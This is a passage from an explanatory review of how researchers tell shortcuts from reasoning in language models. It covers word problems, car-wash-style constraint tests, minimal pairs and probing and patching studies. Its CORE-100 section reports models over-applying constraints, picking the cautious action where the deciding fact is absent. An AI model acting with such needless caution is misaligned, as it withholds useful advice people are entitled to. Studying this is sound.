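Nobody asked the models again about the hard fails, the answers most likely to reflect a real gap in knowledge. Some indirect evidence comes from GLM-5.1, whose hard fails nearly disappeared when it was given a general instruction to check feasibility first. The instruction doesn't say what is wrong with the task, so the model must have supplied much of that itself. But SaliTrap contains no similar requests that are feasible, so we don't know how often the same instruction would make a model object to one,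 such as carrying sand in a bucket.

Tang likewise attributes the errors on BrainBench to knowledge that the models have but don't activate, though he didn't ask for the facts separately. The results of Li and colleagues fit this view, since it would be strange for GPT-5.4 to know almost everything about what people can carry and so little about where a car has to be. A more direct test would ask the models that never raised the problem whether an open funnel holds sand and whether a bucket does. A model that answers both correctly and still plans the 38 trips has the fact but isn't using it.

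## How can a test tell a shortcut from reasoning?

A model that advises driving to the car wash may have taken into account that the car has to be there. But a model that recommends driving for every trip also passes the car wash test, without considering the car.

If a test contains only trick questions, where the obvious answer is always wrong, a solver can get full marks by always avoiding that answer. It can also get full marks on a test of only standard problems by always combining the numbers. Accuracy alone on either test can't show what the solver took into account.

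To help tell a shortcut from reasoning, researchers compare a model's wrong answers with the answer the shortcut would give, change one detail of a question in small steps, or ask the question twice, with and without the fact that decides the answer.

### Which wrong answers does the solver give?

On the planks problem, the shortcut always gives 10, while slips and misreadings can give almost any number. Suppose 16 of a model's 20 wrong answers are 10. Even if one slip in five produced a 10, the probability of 20 independent slips giving that answer 16 or more times would be less than one in ten million. If the 20 wrong answers are instead spread over 4, 6, 7, 9 and 12, the model is making mistakes other than the one that combining the numbers would cause.

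Changing the numbers makes the test stricter. For six planks of 1.5 metres, the shortcut gives 9 and the right answer is 6. For two planks of 3.5 metres, the shortcut gives 7 and the right answer is again 6. A solver that answers 10, 9 and 7 to the three problems is almost certainly multiplying the number of planks by their length.

*MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of faulty mathematical procedures written as computer programs, traces this way of interpreting errors to Brown and Burton, who in 1978 modelled pupils' mistakes as small changes to a correct procedure. For example, some pupils think that 0.29 is greater than 0.3 because 29 is greater than 3. The same rule leads them to rank 0.45 above 0.3, which is right, so a faulty rule can explain some of a pupil's right answers as well as the wrong ones.

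Ambrus, Herendiné Kónya and colleagues sorted Hungarian pupils' answers in this way in *A Cross-sectional Analysis of Students' Answers to a Realistic Word Problem* (2019). In the problem, a king's valet earns one gold coin a week and has saved 6 coins, and the question is how many days he has served. Anything from 30 to 48 days is possible, because he may have started in the middle of a week and may not yet have been paid for the current one. Pupils usually multiply 6 by 7 and answer 42.

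| Answer | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 30.4% | 62.0% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| The same calculation with a slip | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| A realistic answer | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Something else | 57.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 15.6% |
| No answer | 9.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0% |

When only realistic answers counted as correct, accuracy barely rose between second and sixth grade, but the wrong answers changed a lot. Most second-graders gave scattered answers, while four out of five sixth-graders gave the number that the routine calculation produces.

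Even so, a pupil who answers 42 may have thought about the situation, since the 7 isn't in the text and the pupil may have assumed whole weeks. The second-graders' scattered answers may also include other shortcuts, such as adding the 6 and the 1. Such a test can detect only the shortcut whose answer the researchers worked out beforehand.

### Lures

Psychologists use similar scoring for cognitive reflection tests, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer, called the lure. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) sorted the answers of early language models into correct answers, lures and other errors.

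*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier results for 150 newly written questions. People gave the right answer 38% of the time and the lure, a tempting wrong answer, 55% of the time, so nearly all their errors were lures. A GPT-3 model gave the right answer 5% of the time and the lure 80% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 was still wrong on 41% of the questions, but it gave the lure on only 15%, so lures account for less than half of its errors.

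*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from a new four-question test. The 473 adults tested gave the lure in 41% of their answers and another wrong answer in about 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the lure, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave it in about a quarter of its answers. Each prompt told the model to play a person with a certain personality and a certain inclination to reflect, so the models' figures don't describe how they normally behave. A model playing a careless person may give the lure because it fits the role, even if the model could have solved the problem. An answer that matches the lure is therefore good evidence of a shortcut only if the solver was trying to answer correctly.

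Sorting errors is most informative when accuracy alone suggests that a model is guessing. Yang and colleagues mainly studied Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option on a list without writing any reasoning. In one experiment, Jev had to choose one of three rows in a table of payoffs, and an opponent chose one of three columns. In one game, row B pays 54, 2 or 83, depending on the column, and row C pays 86, 85 or 62. Row C has the higher average, but the third column always pays the opponent the most, so a rational opponent will choose it, and in that column row B pays more than row C. Jev gave row C a probability of 79% and row B 13%.

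In games like this, where the row with the highest average is the wrong choice, Jev was right 28% to 37% of the time, depending on how many steps of reasoning the game required. Guessing randomly among the three rows would be right 33% of the time. But Jev chose the row with the highest average 53% to 71% of the time, while random guessing would choose it only 33% of the time. So Jev was following a rule that ignores the opponent rather than guessing.

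Yang and colleagues also prompted Jev separately to predict the opponent's move, and it was right 90% of the time. But it chose the correct row about as often when its prediction was right (32%) as when it was wrong (35%). Once the prompt stated the opponent's move, accuracy rose to at least 97%. These tests used games rather than word problems, but they show how researchers can check whether a solver lacks a fact or fails to use one it has.

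### Remembered answers

A wrong answer can also match the shortcut's answer because the model remembers a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took problems in which the number of workers affects how much they produce, and changed them to be about people walking together. The distance a group walks doesn't depend on how many people are in it, but 52.8% of the models' errors came from including the number of people in the calculation. The models may have been using every number in the text or repeating the method they knew from the original problem, and either would lead to the same wrong answers.

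Sometimes a wrong answer shows that a model is recalling a problem it has seen. *ReverseMath* (2026) reversed problems so that the original answer became part of the question and one of the original numbers became the unknown. Models sometimes still gave the original answer. In one case, a model correctly worked out −1, wrote that a length can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| equals 20. The correct result is 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. Such errors were more common with older problem collections, which models are more likely to have seen in training.

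*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) edited well-known puzzles until they were trivial, and found that the wrong answers of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were usually the answers to the original puzzles. It then rewrote the trivial versions as new stories with the same logic. Every model did better on these, which suggests that resemblance to the famous puzzles caused many of the errors. Without such a comparison, a wrong answer that matches the one a shortcut would give has several possible explanations, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) acknowledges about its own results on language puzzles.

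In the planks problem, a researcher could choose numbers for which memory and the shortcut give different answers. With six planks of 1.5 metres, a model that remembers the original problem might answer 8 or 10, whereas one that multiplies the given numbers will answer 9.

But no choice of numbers helps with the car wash question, because it has only two possible answers. Every error is "walk", whether the model relied on the distance or picked at random. Sorting errors also gives no information about the models that correctly answer "drive".

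### Moving the car wash further away

A second test is to change one detail in small steps. Suppose Steve is sawing four planks into 1-metre pieces, and the length of each plank grows from 2 metres to 3. If he multiplies, his answer rises from 8 through 9, 10 and 11 to 12, but if he pictures the sawing, it stays at 8 until the planks reach 3 metres and then jumps to 12. The pattern of answers shows which method he is using, even though both give the same answers at 2 and 3 metres.

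Li and colleagues did this with the distance to the car wash, which should make no difference to the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, because this allowed them to read the exact probabilities of the two answers. For each question they calculated a score:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score above zero means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". A score of 2.3 means "walk" is about ten times as probable, and −2.3 means the reverse.

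They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same question about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car fully determined the decision, the car wash score would be below zero and the same at every distance. If it only counted as one consideration among others, the car wash curve would have the shape of the coffee curve but lie lower:

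s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a negative constant, the amount by which the constraint pushes the model towards driving.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
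| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

All seven models were more inclined to drive to the car wash than to the coffee shop, so the constraint affected them. But no model's car wash curve was flat. Six models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving at a distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In each model, the car wash and coffee curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Results were similar for filling the tank at a gas station and replacing a tyre.

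Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint shifts the decision without controlling it. That is fair, although the shift is less constant than the formula suggests. For Qwen3-8B, the two scores differ by 8.8 at 10 metres but by only 4.9 on average, so the curves can't be parallel. A high correlation doesn't show that they are, because correlation doesn't measure differences in steepness.

They attribute GPT-OSS-120B's success on the car wash question to an unusually weak preference for walking, which is a harsher judgement than the evidence warrants. The model favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Its score did vary with distance, but a solver who knows that the car has to be there can still be more confident about driving 50 kilometres than 50 metres, because the longer distance is a second good reason to drive. At 10 metres, the model favoured walking for coffee and driving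 to the car wash, both of which are right. On the tyre question, though, it favoured walking at the shortest distances.

The method also didn't let the models write out any reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues appended "Final:" straight after the question and measured the probabilities of the next word. The scores may be different when a model writes a chain of thought first.

In other sweeps, they varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, or the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, but this time the constraint was strong enough that most models chose correctly at every value. So a model can treat a constraint as one consideration among several and still always get the answer right. In another sweep, they gave a gas station increasingly car-related names to see if models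 would choose it for a tyre repair. They drew no conclusion because the last name, "a full-service gas station with a car care center", described a place that might well repair tyres.

### Changing one fact

A sweep needs a cue that can vary by degree, and this form of sweep also needs a model whose probabilities researchers can read. A simpler method uses a minimal pair, two versions of a problem where one small edit changes the correct answer.

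Tests of language understanding have long used this idea. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The vase doesn't fit in the box because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "big". "It" is the vase in the first sentence and the box in the second. A solver that always picks the most recently mentioned object, the box, gets only the second sentence right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) explains that any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it must be wrong in one of them.

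Researchers lose this advantage if they mark the two sentences separately, because that solver still scores 50%. *Back to Square One* (2021) therefore gives each pair the lower of its two sentences' scores. Similarly, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gives credit only if a model answers every version of a question correctly.

Li and colleagues adapted this to unstated constraints. In one version of each scenario the constraint applies, and in the other they have removed it by changing one fact. They then count how often a model chooses the action that respects the constraint, such as driving:

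- pA is the rate of choosing it when the constraint is present.
- pR is the rate of choosing it when the constraint has been removed.

Ordinary accuracy on trick questions is pA. The rate of missing the constraint is 1 − pA. The rate of over-application, which means acting as if the constraint held when it doesn't, is pR. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

S = pA − pR

A perfect solver has S = 1. A solver who ignores the constraint makes the same choice equally often in both versions and has S = 0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two versions, and it follows directly from S:

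balanced accuracy = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Subtracting this from pA shows how far ordinary accuracy overstates or understates a model's performance on the pairs:

pA − (1 + pA − pR) / 2 = (pA + pR − 1) / 2 = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2

The gap is therefore half the difference between the over-application rate and the miss rate. If a model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, a test made up only of trick questions overstates its ability.

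GPT-5.4 had pA = 0.92 and pR = 0.31. Its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805. Ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by about 0.11. The table compares it with some imaginary solvers.

| Solver | pA | pR | S | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the cautious option | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
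| Always follows the misleading cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 | +0.11 |

A solver that always picks the cautious option beats GPT-5.4 by 8 percentage points when the test has only trick questions, but it does no better than a coin flip when the test uses pairs.

Selectivity is also similar to the older practice of counting a pair as solved only if both answers are right. If a solver always gives the same answer to the same question, S equals the share of pairs where both answers are right minus the share where both are wrong. Models very rarely get both versions wrong, so for most of them S is close to the share of pairs solved. Judged by its most frequent answer to each question, GPT-5.4 solved 63 of 100 pairs, over-applied the constraint in 29 and missed it in 8.

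### One hundred pairs

These figures come from CORE-100, a set of 100 such pairs that Li and colleagues tested on ten models in July 2026. The Heuristic Override Benchmark also contains versions with the constraint removed, but they couldn't use it because the two versions differed in too many ways. In the car wash example, the person in one version needs a clean car before a road trip, while the person in the other wants a gift card for a friend's birthday. Only 4 of 100 pairs that the researchers checked counted as minimal.

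The two versions of each scenario in CORE-100 differ in length by at most two words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough to change what a sensible person would do. Twenty volunteers rated the scenarios, five per version, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. At least four of the five had to agree on the best action. Two other people compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. One rejected scenario assumed that jewellery shops don't replace watch batteries, but many do.

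Each model answered every question seven times by choosing between two labelled options, so a simple program could read the answers.

| Model | pA | pR | S (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 (0.75–0.89) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) |
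| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 (0.62–0.80) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 (0.58–0.72) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.56–0.71) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 (0.31–0.51) |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Every model over-applied constraints more often than it missed them. Over-application ranged from 12% to 39%, against 10% for the human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and would rank first on trick questions alone, but it comes fourth on selectivity because it applied the constraint in 19 scenarios where it didn't hold. Scoring by pairs moves DeepSeek R1 up three places to second and GPT-5.4 down two to ninth. The order of the top five is uncertain because their intervals overlap, but the gap between them and GPT-5.4 is too large to be due to chance.

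All ten models took the constraint into account to some extent rather than choosing the cautious option every time. Even Llama 4 Scout chose that option twice as often when the constraint applied as when it didn't.

Misses were most common in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. The models chose correctly in these scenarios 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored only 47% on these scenarios and 100% on all the others. Over-application was about equally common in every kind of scenario.

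Li and colleagues also tested whether models miss constraints because the text doesn't state them. They added either a relevant clause to each question (for example, that the couch is far too heavy to carry) or an irrelevant one of similar length (for example, that it has a light grey cover). The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with the irrelevant one. Models that rarely missed a constraint gained little.

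### Is over-application really a mistake?

Driving to the car wash to buy a gift card still gets the card, but a person who walks there to have the car washed has wasted the trip. A cautious adviser might therefore rather over-apply a constraint than miss it. Selectivity weights both errors equally, so it is a better measure of whether a model responds to the deciding fact than of how useful its advice is.

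The comparison also favours people over models. A scenario entered the collection only if at least four of five raters agreed on each version, so human over-application could not have exceeded 20%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the human figures optimistic. The raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither", while the models had to choose one of the two actions and could not express uncertainty, even when it was justified. A fairer comparison would give the finished questions to new people under the same rules as the models.

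The original car wash question may also have been in the models' training data. Pairs offer some protection against this. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" when it reads about a car wash will raise both its pA and its pR, so its selectivity won't improve.

### A grader that knew too much

When a test lets models answer in their own words, researchers often use another language model as the grader and tell it what the question is about. Li and colleagues checked whether this works for pairs by giving GPT-5.4 a sample of 480 answers from CORE-100 whose correct marks they already knew. GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and it marked all 480 correctly.

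They then added a description of the constraint (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle) and used the same description for both versions of a scenario. GPT-5.4 still marked every answer correctly when the constraint applied. But it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions without the constraint.

The sample contained 120 answers to questions without the constraint, and 24 of them were wrong. The true over-application rate was therefore 20%, but this grader would have reported 99% (119 of 120). Every model would have appeared to always pick the cautious option. A grader needs either a separate description for each version of the question or no description. Fixed answer options avoid the problem.

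### What a correct pair leaves open

A solver can also get both halves of a pair right by using a shortcut. One that has learned to associate couches with vans and lamps with walking will answer both versions correctly without picturing anyone lifting a couch. The clue is in the changed word, so the pair can't expose the shortcut. *Back to Square One* notes that its own scoring still gives full marks if every version contains such clues.

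More varied pairs would make this explanation less likely. A light foam couch or a solid bronze lamp would mislead a solver that relies on the usual associations. But a model could have learned associations for "foam" and "bronze" too, and a large enough set of associations is hard to distinguish from knowing what a person can carry. For this reason, Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. High selectivity means that the answer changes with the deciding fact. To find out how the model represents that fact, researchers have to examine its internal states.

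## What does a model compute internally when it solves a word problem?

If changing "couch" to "lamp" changes a model's advice, the network must have processed the two questions differently at some point. Outside researchers can look for that difference only in open-weight models.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and units called neurons then transform the information at each token. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last token's activations in the last layer.

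### Reading activations and changing them

Probing tests whether a quantity can be read from the activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually of this form:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one token in one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. For the planks problem, they could collect stories about materials that can or can't be rejoined, and check whether a probe can tell the two kinds apart.

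A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. A model that answers 10 must still encode that the story is about wood, if only to write "planks" in its reply, and a probe could pick that up. The probe may also learn to do part of the task itself. One way to check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

Intervention means changing the activations to see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two problems, save the activations from the first (the source), and paste some of them into the run on the second (the target). They often measure the effect like this:

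effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

The score measures how strongly the model favours a particular answer. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model now favours that answer as much as it did on the source problem. Researchers can also switch components off, which they call ablation, or amplify them.

Suppose that patching activations from the problem about 2.5-litre containers into the planks problem changed the answer from 8 to 10. We would know that those activations affect the answer, but the change might come from any difference between the two texts. Patching therefore works best on minimal pairs, problems that differ only in the feature being studied.

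### A small model trained on invented problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small network from scratch only on word problems generated by a program. The network had almost the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In one problem, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The sum is 7 because counting restarts from 0 after 22 to keep the numbers small.

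The sentences came in random order, and the problems could include quantities that the question didn't require. The solutions in the training data included only the quantities that were needed. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind. After training on problems with at most 21 operations, it also solved most problems with up to 32. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion possible solution outlines, far too many for a network with about 100 million parameters to store.

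The model's solutions rarely included an unnecessary step. Ye and colleagues therefore used probes to test whether the model could distinguish necessary from unnecessary quantities before it wrote anything. The probes classified 99.6% of the quantities correctly in problems with 21 operations and 95.5% in problems with 32.

The probe also revealed some of the model's mistakes in advance. When the researchers changed existing problems to ask about a different quantity, the model included more unnecessary steps. In the hardest set, its correct solutions contained 1,566 unnecessary quantities, and the probe had classified 1,196 of them (76%) as necessary. The probe classified 92% of all quantities in that set correctly. Many of the extra steps therefore did not come from randomly sampling tokens.

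To probe a quantity, Ye and colleagues added its name to the end of the text and read the activations just after it. The model may not have worked out whether the quantity was necessary until it reached the name. The results show that this information was available before the model began its solution, but not that the model had already marked every quantity as necessary or unnecessary. The same objection applies to the paper's claim that the model works out which quantities depend on which before it has seen a question, because adding the names of two quantities to the text is much like asking about them.

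Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. They deliberately left out common sense, such as knowing that a burning candle gets shorter, so none of their problems involves anything like the offcuts in the planks problem. Their training data also taught the model to leave out unnecessary quantities, whereas nearly every number in GSM8K is needed. The study shows that a network of this kind can learn to select the relevant quantities, but chatbots trained on other text may not have learned to.

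### Many narrow rules for one sum

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last token, and neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for most of this ability.

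Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to, say, an even first number. No single neuron works out 158. The network adds up their contributions, roughly like this:

score(r) = a₁(x, y) × v₁(r) + a₂(x, y) × v₂(r) + …

Here x and y are the two numbers being added, and r is a possible result. a₁(x, y) is how active the first neuron is for those numbers, and v₁(r) is how strongly that neuron promotes r. For example, three rules might promote results from 150 to 180, results ending in 8, and results from 155 to 165. Only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest score.

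Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all neurons of one type. Accuracy on the sums that those neurons' rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. The model still got some of these sums right because other rules also contributed to the correct answer.

They conclude that the models neither memorize sums nor follow a general method like the one children learn for written subtraction. But this conclusion covers only calculation, because "226 − 68 =" already states the operation. On the planks problem, a model that multiplies 4 by 2.5 and gets 10 has calculated correctly but made its mistake earlier, when it chose what to calculate. A model that understood the sawing could use the same narrow rules to work out 4 × 2.

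### Do errors come from the expression or the calculation?

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested separately whether models can write the expression that solves a problem and whether they can calculate its value. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and the question is how much she earns. The researchers asked models for the answer, for the value of 12 × (50/60), or for the expression without its value. In a fourth version, Weng earns x dollars an hour and works y minutes, and the model has to write x × (y/60).

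Without a chain of thought, the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were better at writing expressions than at calculating their values. A chain of thought raised accuracy on the pure calculations by 58.7 points on average across four models, but raised accuracy on expressions with letters by only 6.7. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that a wrong final answer often reflects weak arithmetic rather than poor reasoning.

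Without a chain of thought, however, Llama 3 8B wrote the correct expression, with letters in place of numbers, for only 45.7% of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen2.5 32B did so for 76.8%. On standard problems, a model can also get the correct expression by using the shortcut.

Cheng and colleagues then used patching on simple problems of one or two steps. They took activations from a problem that requires 5 + 3 and pasted them into one that requires 11 − 7. When the activations came from layers 13 and 14 of Llama 3 8B, the answer 18 (11 + 7) became more likely, so the patch had transferred the addition but not the numbers. Activations from layer 15 onwards also transferred the numbers, and the model's answer shifted towards 8.

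Copying activations from a problem with the answer x − y into one that requires 5 + 3 made the model favour 2 (5 − 3) over 8, so the source problem didn't need to contain numbers. This worked about as well when the two problems told unrelated stories.

So the network represents the operation before calculating, and separately from the numbers and the story. That representation is a simple form of the mathematical model that Strohmaier and colleagues claimed language models bypass. But the experiment doesn't show how the network got from the story to the operation. In the researchers' example, the addition story uses the verb "buys" and the subtraction story uses "eats". A network that translated "buys" directly into addition would also represent the operation before calculating.

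Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about where errors arise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve GSM8K problems by writing only equations, in one of three notations:

- numbers, such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9
- symbols, such as v0 − v1 − v2 = v3
- descriptive names, such as "eggs laid" minus "eggs eaten"

They scored both the model's own final answer and the answer a program calculated from the model's equations. If the model often wrote the right equations but miscalculated, the program's answers would score higher.

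| Notation | GSM8K, model | GSM8K, program | GSM-Symbolic, model | GSM-Symbolic, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 67.85% | 67.63% | 63.68% | 65.70% |
| Symbols | 52.46% | 58.91% | 46.66% | 57.84% |
| Descriptive names | 66.41% | 60.50% | 62.54% | 64.00% |

Chung and Toshniwal conclude that the main difficulty is choosing the equations, not calculating. The results for numbers support this, since the program did little better than the model. The results for symbols fit less well, because the program scored 6 to 11 points higher than the model. With descriptive names, the program did worse than the model on GSM8K, so in at least about 6% of cases the model gave the right answer even though its equations didn't lead to it.

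They also conclude that meaningful names help a model find the right equations. Names may help somewhat, since the program scored about 6 points higher with names than with symbols on GSM-Symbolic. On GSM8K, the difference was only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the models in the first had to do the whole calculation at once, whereas the equation-only model wrote it out in small steps. Arithmetic causes most errors when a model can't write anything down. When it can, and the numbers are small, most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong equations, which is the kind of error the shortcut would cause.

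### Tracing a distractor through the network

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied what happens inside Llama 3.3 70B when a problem contains a remark like the one about the five small kiwis, using remarks they wrote themselves. With a chain of thought, the model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 78.0% of those with a misleading remark. It solved 89.8% when the same number appeared in a neutral remark and 94.1% when the neutral remark had no number. So an extra number alone lowered accuracy somewhat, but a remark that seemed to call for an operation lowered it much more.

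*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that any token in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more probable in the model's output. This may be one reason why an irrelevant number does harm, since the model could become more likely to write it down. It wouldn't explain which operation the model then applies to the number.

On ordinary problems, Qu and Gomes found a sequence of steps like the one in Cheng and colleagues' study. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. By about layer 36, the network seems to have selected the operations, (x − y − z) × u. The numbers reach the last token at layer 40, and the later layers compute the answer, 18.

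To find where a misleading remark disrupts the model, Qu and Gomes took problems that the model solved with a neutral remark but not with a misleading one. They replaced the activations for the misleading version's text with those from the neutral version, one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the model's preference for the right answer, with an effect of about 1. By layer 36 the effect was only 0.10, because the misleading information had already spread to later tokens. Since the network selects the operations in the same layers, Qu and Gomes conclude that the remark disrupts this selection rather than the reading of the text or the arithmetic.

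They then looked for the attention heads responsible. In layers 23 to 36, they found 163 heads that, when attending to the remark, promoted the first sentence using the irrelevant number, and 134 that worked against it. Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads.

However, the heads can't be separated cleanly into helpful and harmful ones. Doubling the 163 promoting heads also corrected 33% of the wrong answers, and switching them off reduced accuracy on problems without distractors from 100% to 6%. The random heads came from other layers, so the comparison is better evidence that layers 23 to 36 matter than that these particular heads do. The results were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, and the importance of the two groups of heads varied across models.

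With both groups of heads switched off, the model often failed to choose the right operations. In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles across, so the right answer is 398 / 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes. With both groups off, the model answered 398. With random heads off instead, it chose the right operations but miscalculated and got 5,570. Two people who didn't know which heads were off classified 60 wrong solutions from each condition. They attributed 91% of the failures with both groups off to wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% of those with random heads off.

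These results help locate the error but don't explain why the model makes it. A model that treats the remark about small kiwis as a request to leave them out would also choose the wrong operations. That explanation is hard to rule out because the researchers deliberately chose remarks that could mislead.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers weaker evidence from a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The model's attention to distractors was much higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is a correlation, so the extra attention may have caused the errors or merely accompanied them.

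*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) studied unstated constraints by applying patching to two open-weight models that tend to make opposite kinds of mistake. It found that the models also differ internally, which their overall accuracy doesn't show. As the title suggests, a model can fail to act on a constraint even when it has the information. Tests like those of Li and colleagues, who changed the distance to the car wash, can't show from the answers alone whether a model lacks the information or doesn't use it.

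### Do models only match patterns?

The evidence is against pattern matching in the sense of finding a stored problem and reusing its solution. The small network solved problems longer than any it had seen, and those problems had far more outlines than it could have memorized. In Llama 3 8B, an operation taken from one story worked on the numbers in another.

But models can be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names in 677 GSM8K problems or wrote the numbers in another form, and found that these changes made three small models fail surprisingly often. If a network always discarded the names before choosing the operations, a new name would make no difference. Adjusting the networks to repair the failures corrected only 5% to 12% of them, depending on the model.

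"Pattern" can also be meant much more broadly, to include the narrow rules for arithmetic and the link between "buys" and addition. The claim is then probably true, but it no longer excludes reasoning, because a network could also learn the pattern that sawn wood can't be rejoined. Whether a model is taking the shortcut depends on whether its patterns include such facts about the situation.

### Do models form situation models?

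An equation inside the network is not yet a situation model, which the network would have to use to choose the equation.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of tracking using stories about objects in seven boxes. For example, Box 1 holds a peach, and someone adds a watch and then an apple from Box 0. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

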